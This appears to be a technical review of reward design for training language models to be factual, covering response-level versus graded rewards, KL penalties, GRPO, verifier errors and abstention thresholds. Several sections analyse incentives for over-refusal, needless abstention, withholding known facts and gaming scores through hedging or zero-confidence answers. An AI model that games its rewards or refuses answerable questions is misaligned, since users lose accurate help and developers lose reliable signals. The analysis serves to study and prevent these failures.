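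In the simplest gated version, the reward is the coverage C if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Adding a claim that raises coverage by Δ increases the expected reward if the chance p that the claim is true exceeds C/(C + Δ). If the question calls for ten equally weighted points, this threshold is 0.50 for the second point, 0.75 for the fourth and 0.90 for the tenth. A truism adds no coverage, so it never helps. For an additive reward that credits only true content, the threshold is Q/(Q + wΔ), where Q is the chance that the answer passes without the new claim and w is the weight on coverage. With wΔ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.89 for an answer that passes 77 percent of the time but 0.55 for one that passes 12 percent of the time. The additive threshold is therefore lower when the answer will probably fail anyway, whereas the gated threshold doesn't depend on Q.

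### When errors are correlated

Errors often have a common cause. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims in the biography it writes will be wrong. This correlation doesn't change the expected precision of a given set of claims, which is the average of their individual probabilities of being true. It also doesn't change the expected smoothed precision, or the expected reward under a fixed penalty per false claim.

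Correlation between claims does change the response-level score, which depends on the chance that all the claims are right together. If two claims each have a 90 percent chance of being right and are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, both are right 90 percent of the time, so adding the second claim doesn't lower the score. If they are never wrong at the same time, both are right only 80 percent of the time. In general, a new claim multiplies the score by its chance of being right given that all the others are right. That chance can't exceed 1, so even a correlated claim can't raise the score. A response-level reward therefore gives a small penalty for elaborating on a risk the answer has already taken and a larger one for adding an unrelated risk.

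The same contrast appears in research on classifiers that assign several labels to one item. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that if the loss counts wrong labels one by one, each label's own probability is enough to find the best prediction, even when labels depend on each other. An all-or-nothing loss requires information about how the labels occur together. Similarly, a model trained on a response-level reward has to estimate how likely its claims are to all be true together, which is harder than estimating the probability of each claim separately.

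In the GPT-4o biographies, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts and almost none at greater distances. When they planted an error in the first sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent without the planted error. Multiplying the individual claims' chances of being correct therefore looks like a fair approximation within an ordinary biography. But the correlation formula subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it can't detect cases where the model gets nearly everything wrong, such as when it describes the wrong person. If the model can't predict when this will happen, the product underestimates how often long answers pass.

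### When one error matters more

All the thresholds above treat claims as equally important. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much equal weighting can miss. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions, then make two altered copies of each, one with the most important piece of information falsified and one with it removed. One falsified answer calls Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision only from 82.6 to 76.6 percent. Removing it left precision at 82.8 percent, even though the responses no longer answered the questions.

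Precision on the claims that a language model had labelled vital fell from 72.8 to 48.7 percent when the key fact was false. Wanner and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing check on the vital claims alone, which flagged 90 percent of the falsified answers but also 45 percent of the unaltered ones. Used as a reward, this check would give zero to almost half of ordinary answers and would not penalize errors in minor details.

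Weighting claims by importance can still reward a model for leaving out the main point. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines weighted precision as the total weight of the true claims divided by that of all claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true, p, exceeds the current weighted average, whatever the claim's weight. If the average is 0.8 and the model is 70 percent sure of the main point, omitting it gives a higher expected score than including it, and the difference grows with the claim's weight. A score with importance weights therefore also needs to measure what the answer omits. *MAD-Fact* adds weighted recall, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts in a reference source by relevance and salience to measure how many of the important ones an answer contains.

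Scoring true and false claims separately lets a developer treat valuable claims differently from dangerous ones. If a true claim adds u₁ to the reward and a false one subtracts u₂, including a claim raises the expected reward only when its probability of being true exceeds u₂/(u₁ + u₂). This threshold depends only on the ratio of u₂ to u₁. For a drug dose, where a mistake could do serious harm, a penalty of 99 and a reward of 1 set the threshold at 0.99. For the direct answer to a harmless question, a penalty of 3 and a reward of 5 set it at 0.375. A response-level reward can't make this distinction, because a wrong dose and a wrong publication year both reduce the score to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges a similar limit in its own theory, which can treat a long answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error but doesn't distinguish errors of different magnitude.

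*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a training reward that groups paraphrases of the same claim, so that repetition can't dilute an error, and weights each group's penalty by salience. The weight depends on how closely the claim matches the sentences of the answer. It reflects how prominent the claim is in the text, not how much harm a mistake would do, so a wrong dose mentioned in passing could get a low weight.

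## What theory says about learning and the spread of answers

An inclusion threshold shows whether adding one more claim would raise an answer's expected reward. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, and training shifts those probabilities from their initial values. A model that rarely makes errors may give many different answers or repeat a few safe ones. Which of these happens depends on the reward, the KL penalty, and how much the algorithm can learn from the answers it samples.

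### The ideal end point

Suppose first that a model could set the probability of each possible answer separately. For a given prompt, training would then maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over all sets of probabilities that sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation of the best choice. Add a Lagrange multiplier c for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

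r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

Under a response-level reward, the multiplier is exp(1/β) for an error-free answer and 1 for any other. If β = 0.5 and the starting model gives an error-free answer 20 percent of the time, the error-free answers get a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and the rest keep 0.8, so the ideal model is error-free 1.48/2.28, or 65 percent, of the time. The probability of every error-free answer rises by the same factor, so if the starting model is three times as likely to give one error-free biography as another, the ideal model is too. Chen, Asai and colleagues make this theoretical claim in the 2026 version of the Binary RAR paper, writing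 that their method lowers the probability of answers with errors but preserves the distribution of those without.

A graded reward separates clean answers from flawed ones less sharply than a response-level reward does. With β = 0.5, an answer with one error in ten claims has 82 percent of a clean answer's weight under the graded reward and 14 percent under the response-level reward, relative to their starting probabilities. The table shows the ideal result for a model that starts with 20 percent clean answers, 50 percent with a tenth of their claims wrong, and 30 percent with half their claims wrong.

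| | Error-free | One claim in ten wrong | Half the claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Response-level, β = 0.5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Plain precision, β = 0.5 | 28% | 57% | 15% |
| Response-level, β = 0.04 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain precision, β = 0.04 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Either reward, β = 0.003 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The contrast is large at β = 0.5 but disappears at 0.003, a value that Chen, Asai and colleagues used. With a penalty that weak, even a 0.1 loss in precision rules out an answer. If two models trained at such a β turn out differently, the difference must come from what each verifier counts as an error or from the path training takes, rather than from the ideal end points.

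As β approaches zero, the optimal model under a 0/1 reward approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. This is the starting model with every failing answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Of all models that never fail the check, it has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

Dymetman also shows how to choose β for a desired pass rate μ, if A is the starting model's pass rate:

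β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A))

A target pass rate of 90 percent requires a β of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β therefore sets different target pass rates for different models. Values like 0.003 are far below this range and set a target of practically 100 percent for any of them.

Filtering can change the typical length of an answer even though it preserves the proportions among clean answers. Suppose the starting model writes five-claim answers half the time and 20-claim answers the other half, and that each claim is independently right 95 percent of the time. Then 77 percent of the short answers are clean but only 36 percent of the long ones, so 68 percent of the filtered model's answers are short. If each claim is right 80 percent of the time, 97 percent of the filtered model's answers are short. The share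 of short answers rises because more of the starting model's clean answers were short, while the relative probability of any two clean answers stays the same.

### Which rewards keep the proportions

The theorem shows less of a difference between Binary RAR and plain precision than it might seem to. Plain precision gives a 1 to every answer whose claims are all supported, so those answers also share a multiplier and keep their relative probabilities. Binary RAR extends this treatment to answers with claims that the documents don't mention and answers with no claims at all.

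Reward terms that depend on length or quality change the starting model's proportions among clean answers. Smoothed precision gives a clean answer with eight claims a reward 0.39 higher than a clean answer with one. This favours the longer answer by a factor of 2.2 at β = 0.5 and about 17,000 at β = 0.04. A relevance term worth 0.1 favours the answers that the judge prefers by a factor of 1.2 at the higher β and 12 at the lower. A detail term works in the same way. A developer who wants fuller answers than the starting model tends to give has to change the proportions somehow, so these effects are not necessarily a fault.

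GRPO doesn't optimise exactly for any of these end points. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that its expected update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective because it divides by the standard deviation. The formula is a guide to what the objective favours, but a real training run may end some way from the predicted end point.

### Collapse onto a few safe answers

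A network can't set every answer's probability separately, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. Dymetman argues that this can reverse the effect of a small β. To match the filtered model, the network would have to coordinate its choices at every token so that all the clean answers keep their original proportions. Putting nearly all the probability on one clean answer is much easier, since the network then only has to learn which token comes next at each position. If the network can't match the filtered model, the model with the highest achievable pass rate may be one that has memorised a few answers.

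The KL penalty discourages this, but less strongly as β falls. Raising the pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the reward, which offsets the penalty on an additional divergence of 0.01/β. That divergence is 0.02 when β is 0.5 and 3.3 when β is 0.003. Keeping only a fraction f of the clean answers, measured by their probability, adds log(1/f) to the divergence. When β is 0.003, a network could therefore increase its net reward by losing up to 96 percent of its clean answers in exchange for one more percentage point of pass rate.

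Dymetman illustrates the argument with a toy model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model in training chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2 it puts 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97 percent on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49 percent to the six passing sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

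Lack of memory was only part of the cause. The toy model still collapsed at small β when Dymetman let it see both earlier tokens, which made it able to represent the filtered model. Early training pushed it towards passing sequences, and it settled on a single sequence before it could spread out. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and 27 sequences are weak evidence about a network with billions of parameters. But for factual questions there is a more basic reason to expect that a network will not match the filtered model. To match it, the network would have to distinguish its false statements from its true ones. It can learn to do this on training prompts through repeated checks. On a new question it can rely only on its own confidence, and the way to avoid errors is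 to make safer claims, which again leads to the short answers that the inclusion thresholds favour.

Collapse can also occur with graded scores. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward in general, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. Plain precision, like an all-or-nothing score, gives full marks to a single memorised answer if all its claims are supported.

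Dymetman suggests measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the filtered model to the model in training, which penalizes dropping clean answers. This may leave most of the errors in place. In the toy example, the version of the memory-limited model that did best on this measure kept the variety of answers but passed only 39 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the starting model.

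### How often a group carries a signal

To approach any end point, a model has to sample answers that score differently. Under GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores, and a strict response-level reward can produce many such groups. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80 percent chance of passing. Only 1.2 percent of answers pass on all 20, and all eight answers in a group score zero 91 percent of the time. In a batch of 16 prompts, the model would learn from only one or two on average.

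| Chance that each claim passes | Answers with no failed claim | Groups without a signal, response-level | Groups without a signal, plain precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 91% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 20% | 20% |

The problem fades quickly as the model improves. In the last row, the groups without a signal are those in which all eight answers are perfect, so partial credit would add nothing. A lenient definition of failure also helps. If only contradicted claims fail, at the 2.8 percent rate that Song and colleagues measured, about 1 percent of groups give no signal. Binary RAR therefore has this problem much less than a rule that requires every claim to be supported.

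Averages also hide differences between questions. With a response-level reward, the model learns most from questions that it can already answer without errors some of the time, and very little from obscure ones, where its errors are concentrated. Some algorithms discard groups of responses that provide no learning signal, including the GRPO variant DAPO, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors. This saves computation, but it doesn't help the model learn from the hardest questions.

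The scarcity also affects other training methods. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained some of their baselines on fixed sets of good and bad answers. They chose those answers by precision because Binary RAR's zero-or-one scores made generating the data inefficient.

Pass/fail rewards can be very sparse, as a medical study shows. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about the heart. A judge compared each answer with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. The researchers then applied several reward formulas to the same 6,000 judged answers, which came in 1,000 groups of six. A pass/fail rule rewarded only 21 answers, while a graded rule gave at least some credit to 62.2 percent. One answer that received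 no pass/fail reward had a rubric score of 0.92 out of 1. Under the pass/fail rule, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing answer and so carried no signal.

These rubrics require completeness as well as accuracy, so they are far harder to satisfy than a check for false claims. The judge also had to decide whether the answer matched the criterion and reject any ambiguity, which may have made passing even harder. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't train a model on the pass/fail rule, so the count doesn't show how such a model would have developed. Partial credit alone didn't ensure a large gain. Their two graded rewards raised accuracy on a held-out test from 36 percent to about 50 percent, while two graded schemes from earlier work reached only 40 and 41 percent.

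### When partial credit teaches only the easier part

A steady signal can also train the model to favour a worse answer. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified setting in which the training push on an answer equals its current probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average). A common, mediocre answer can then gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

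Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but training pushes the mediocre one up more than 17 times as strongly because it is sampled 20 times as often. As the mediocre answer becomes dominant, the average rises towards 0.8, the best answer becomes even rarer, and progress towards it nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If the mediocre answer got −1 instead, only the best answer would have a positive advantage, and the model would move straight towards it.

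To test this on a real model, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that carried two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

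In some runs with a large initial gap between the two instructions, the model learned both quickly under partial credit, even though learning failed under the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues conclude that how easily a model learns an instruction doesn't depend only on the starting probabilities. Learning from an all-or-nothing reward also requires at least an occasional full success, which can be rare in long answers, as the sparse-signal arithmetic shows.

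It isn't clear which case a biography resembles. In theory, training is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre answer when that answer shares features with the best one, and a biography with 18 true claims out of 20 shares most of its text with a perfect one. Learning to get the 19th claim right should then help with the 20th. Getting stuck seems more likely when easy and hard claims call for different behaviour, for example when general statements pass easily but the question asks for exact dates. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports a related problem in programming, where rewards for partial success on a program's tests carry a bias that misguides training, and corrects it by weighting the tests by difficulty. Plain precision counts easy and hard claims equally.

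### When the verifier is wrong

If a verifier wrongly fails 2 percent of true claims and the reward requires every claim to pass, about a third of fully correct 20-claim answers will fail, since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67 when errors are independent. If the reward is instead precision, the fraction of claims that pass, those answers lose only 0.02 on average.

These false alarms hurt long answers most under a response-level rule. A perfect one-claim answer passes 98 percent of the time, but a perfect 50-claim answer passes only 36 percent of the time. Because training responds to the average reward, random false alarms change the proportions among clean answers. In the ideal model, the odds of a perfect one-claim answer over a perfect 20-claim answer rise by an additional factor of 1.9 at β = 0.5 and about 2,500 at β = 0.04. Under plain precision, both answers average 0.98, so their proportions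 stay the same.

False alarms also make the signal sparser. If claims are true 95 percent of the time and the verifier catches every false one, a 2 percent false-alarm rate cuts the share of 20-claim answers that pass from 36 to 24 percent. The share of eight-answer groups that give no signal rises from 3 to 11 percent. *TinyV* (2025), a study of training on reasoning problems, found that failing correct answers slows learning in this way, especially early in training.

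The theory is more reassuring about mistakes that don't depend on length. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with an imperfect 0/1 verifier and finds that learning goes in the right direction as long as good answers pass more often than bad ones. The gap between the two pass rates sets the speed. Suppose the same verifier also misses a tenth of false claims. A fully correct 20-claim answer then passes 67 percent of the time and one with a single false claim passes 7 percent of the time. The gap is 0.60, so training would need about 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. This holds only for errors that are spread evenly. If one type of falsehood always passes, training does not penalize it, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

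All these figures assume that the verifier checks each claim separately. Binary RAR checks each answer only once, so its false alarms don't necessarily multiply in the same way, although a longer answer still gives the verifier more to misread.

GRPO can cancel a graded reward's greater tolerance of false alarms because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are perfect, with 20 claims each, and the verifier wrongly fails one claim in one answer. Under plain precision, that answer scores 0.95 and the others score 1. The standard deviation is 0.017, so the misjudged answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A response-level reward would produce the same advantages by scoring the misjudged answer 0. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 96 percent of such groups contain at least one false alarm, so the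 model would be learning almost entirely from noise under either reward. Without the division, the misjudged answer's advantage would be −0.04 under plain precision and −0.88 under the response-level reward.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves a general version of this result. In groups of eight, the division changes the relative size of 0/1 rewards by a factor of at most 1.51, but when the reward is a fraction, it can magnify one vote out of n by a factor of n. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained well on fractional rewards once the researchers controlled the length of the model's lists. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers when rewards came from a learned judge, but made little difference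 on mathematics problems with exact 0/1 scores.

Noise from the false alarms matters most when the answers in a group are about equally good. If 80 percent of claims are true, the precision of 20-claim answers has a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the false alarms add noise of about 0.03. Real differences between answers therefore account for most of the variation, but they shrink as the model improves. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

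*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, finds in theory that the division speeds up learning while the prompts still differ a lot from one another, but helps little once the model can learn only from a few similar prompts. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who keep the division, attribute part of their precision-trained model's instability to verifier noise. Some of that instability may come from the algorithm rather than from partial credit.

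## What theory says about admitting uncertainty

The calculations so far mostly assume that the model gives an answer. It can also say "I don't know", and whether it learns to do so depends on the score the developer assigns to that response. The choice is clearest on short questions, where abstaining is the only cautious option. Suppose the model has a chance p of getting a question right. A correctness-only reward gives an average reward of p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better unless the guess is certain to be wrong, in which case the two are equal.

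### The argument against correctness-only scoring

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, builds on this comparison. The first half of its argument is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text has no errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training should correct this, but developers judge their models by benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the four researchers examined grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

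A right-or-wrong grader gives 1 to at least one possible answer and 0 to every abstention. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers, at least one has a positive chance of scoring 1, so the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date it names. The paper is about benchmarks, but the proof also applies to a training reward that scores answers and abstentions the same way.

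The successor article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all the questions and gets more than three quarters of the set wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it scores slightly lower on accuracy.

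They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The 2025 version adds a line to each question that gives the confidence threshold t and the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). The SAT and GRE once penalised wrong answers too. Stating the penalty matters because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator, for example, is more harmful than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, no single imperfect model can be best for every use.

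To see how scoring affects the choice of model, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four models, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped when the same penalty was applied but not stated, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.28. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

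A stated penalty helps only if the model acts on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions although the instructions set the threshold at only 10 percent.

### When refusing pays as much as being right

Binary RAR, from Chen, Asai and colleagues, goes to the opposite extreme and gives an abstention a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, so the reward alone never makes answering better than abstaining. Only the KL penalty encourages answering, by keeping the model close to its starting behaviour.

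Take a question that the starting model gets right 20 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent of the time, and on which it abstains in the remaining 5 percent. Multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling, as before, gives the ideal end points:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Correctness-only, β = 0.5 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
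| Correctness-only, β near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Binary RAR, β = 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Binary RAR, β near 0 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Under Binary RAR, right answers and abstentions get the same multiplier, so the KL penalty preserves answers in the sense that right answers stay four times as common as abstentions at any β.

However, the table assumes that training can make right answers more likely without doing the same for wrong ones. That is possible on questions the model has trained on, but on a new question it may have no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the model can choose only whether to answer, and 20 in every 95 answers are right, as at the start. The average reward for answering is then 0.21. At β = 0.5, the ideal model is right 17 percent of the time, wrong 63 percent of the time, and abstains 20 percent of the time. As β approaches 0, its abstention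 rate approaches 100 percent.

The general formula for this choice is:

log(odds of answering) = log(starting odds of answering) − (1 − p)/β

The model answers more often than not only if p exceeds 1 − β × log(starting odds). With starting odds of 19 to 1, that means p above 0.88 when β is 0.04, and above 0.991 when β is 0.003. With the weaker KL penalty, the model will therefore usually abstain even when it is 95 percent certain of an answer. The cutoff is lower on questions where the starting model almost never abstains. If it abstains once in a million tries, the cutoff at β = 0.003 falls to 0.96, and training will hardly ever sample an abstention to reinforce.

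Chen, Asai and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the easiest way to raise the reward while changing the model little is to keep confident answers and abstain on uncertain questions. They also report that a moderate KL penalty preserved the starting model's accuracy. Under the formula, this result again suggests that early stopping ended training well short of the optimum.

### The answer-or-abstain threshold

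A developer can avoid both extremes by choosing three payoffs: 1 for a right answer, a for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. Answering pays p − c(1 − p) on average. This exceeds a if

p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* traces the rule to a 1970 result by Chow. The most common ternary reward is +1, 0 and −1, which is the default in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or one half. A reward of +2, +1 and −1 is more generous to abstention. Dividing it by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the threshold is (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or two thirds.

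| Right / "I don't know" / wrong | Answer if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 (correctness-only) | 0 |
| 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 / 0.3 / −1 | 0.65 |
| 2 / 1 / −1 | 0.67 |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 / 1 / 0 (Binary RAR) | 1, so never |

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions with four options, varying only the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 0.25. A blind guess already has that chance, so a model should never do better by abstaining, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.65, and one model abstained on every question. It had been right on about 47 percent of questions before training, well below the threshold, but a model that could pick out its surest answers would still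 have given some of them.

A penalty for errors and a credit for abstaining can set the same confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of 3 with no credit is equivalent to a credit of 0.75 with no penalty. GRPO computes the same advantages in both cases. In variants that skip the division by the standard deviation, the penalty version produces advantages four times as large, so a KL penalty with the same β restrains the policy less.

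The threshold applies to the model's current chance of being right, which can change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a version of this rule in seven settings, including abstention on grade-school mathematics. In that setting, the starting model was right on 70.1 percent of the training problems when it answered, so it should keep answering if the credit for abstaining is below 0.701, or equivalently if the penalty for an error is below 2.34. No run that started on the favourable side of the threshold collapsed in any of the seven settings. A run that starts slightly on the wrong side can recover if practice raises the model's accuracy enough before it stops trying.

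A model can also miss the threshold because its decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained with an error penalty drifts towards refusing everything, including questions it could answer profitably. The main condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. The pressure to abstain on hard questions then spills over to easier ones. The KL penalty doesn't reliably stop this, because its pull back towards answering fades as answers become rare. (Once they are very rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also moves the learned threshold to one half, whatever penalty the developer chose.)

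### Long answers that make no claims

Plain precision is undefined for a total refusal, so researchers who measure finished models either exclude refusals or count them as zero. In training, the convention becomes part of the incentive. Suppose a group has three answers with precision of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, plus one refusal:

| Score for the refusal | Advantages of the three answers | Advantage of the refusal |
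|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.12, +0.52, −0.07 | −1.57 |
| 1 | +0.65, −0.39, −1.43 | +1.17 |
| Excluded | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | None |

If the refusal scores 0, training discourages it most and barely changes the probability of the half-wrong answer. If it scores 1, training encourages it most, and even the answer with 70 percent precision becomes less likely. If it is excluded, training neither rewards nor punishes it directly. This scoring convention is easy to overlook. For example, the claim-extraction instructions that Chen, Asai and colleagues use for their precision reward require an empty list when there are no claims, but don't specify the score for an empty list.

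Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), avoids the undefined case by giving a refusal 0/1, or 0. Any answer with some chance of containing a true claim scores higher on average. Three guesses about an obscure person, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, have an expected score of 0.3/4, or 0.075. Training therefore favors guessing over refusing, as it does under a correctness-only reward. The formula still rewards caution within an answer, because leaving out a single doubtful claim, such as the 0.6 claim in the four-claim example, can raise the expected score.

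With 1 point per true claim and a fixed penalty per false one, the decision to refuse is consistent with the decision about which claims to make. A refusal makes no claims, so it scores 0 without any special convention, and the model should refuse exactly when no claim is likely enough to be true to be worth making.

An all-or-nothing reward can also set a threshold for refusing if it gives less for less detailed answers. Under the 2025 reward by Wang and colleagues, a refusal that passes the factual check as a minimal answer receives 0.8, so a detailed answer has a higher expected reward only if its chance of being entirely supported exceeds 0.8. Before training, 5 percent of Qwen3-4B's biographies passed the check, so refusing would have had a much higher expected reward.

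### Partial answers and hedges

Between answering in full and refusing, a model can give what it knows and admit the rest. Suppose a question asks for three facts about a scientist. The model is 95 percent sure of two of them and 30 percent sure of the third, the chances are independent, and an admission of ignorance doesn't count as a claim. The average scores are:

| Reward | Guess the third fact | Admit not knowing it | Refuse entirely |
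|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, all three facts required | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary RAR | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Plain precision | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0, 1 or excluded |
| Smoothed precision | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 1 per true claim, −1 per false claim | 1.40 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Coverage if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0 |

Every reward except correctness-only is higher when the model admits that it doesn't know a fact than when it guesses, and the difference is largest under Binary RAR. A response-level rule therefore gives the model a strong incentive to admit what it doesn't know. But the same rule gives an even higher reward if the model also withholds the two facts it almost certainly knows. The coverage reward in the last row corrects this, because a refusal includes none of the facts.

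Hedged claims are harder to score. "He may have been born in Lyon" is useful if the model is 60 percent sure, and isn't strictly false if he was born in Paris. Chen, Asai and colleagues' instructions for extracting claims reduce a "may be" or "might be" statement to the underlying factual association, provided that documents or user reports could confirm it. A wrong hedge can then lower the reward as much as a wrong assertion, so the model gains nothing by expressing doubt. If a verifier instead accepted every hedge, the model could get a full score by adding "may" to every sentence. The instructions for Binary RAR's verifier don't mention hedges, so the result depends on how the verifier interprets the sentence.

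A numerical confidence can be scored more precisely. The model answers and states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward under the Brier score is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is strictly proper, meaning the average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for stating 0.5 and 0.70 for stating 1.

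A model can also exploit the Brier score, because an answer that is certainly wrong gets full marks if the model states a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. Their model always answers during training, and whoever deploys it chooses a confidence threshold and replaces answers below it with "I don't know". A medical service and a quiz app could then use the same model with different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also trains a model to state calibrated probabilities, including for single claims, so that the model can flag the doubtful parts of an answer instead of withholding all of it. Stated probabilities can sound odd in conversation, however, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

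### Correct and needless abstention

An abstention is correct if the model's chance of answering correctly is below the threshold that suits the use, and needless if it is above. For example, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right abstains needlessly if the threshold is 0.5, but correctly if it is 0.75. A simpler test forces the model to answer and counts the abstention as correct if that answer is wrong, though the result for a single question depends partly on luck.

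Most factuality rewards depend only on the text of the answer and the evidence. If one model can give the year of a battle and another can't, but both reply "I don't know", they earn the same reward. Such rewards can deter needless abstention only through the points a model loses by not answering. If a correct answer earns +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, a model with a 90 percent chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average by abstaining. Under Binary RAR, the same model gains an average of 0.1 points by abstaining.

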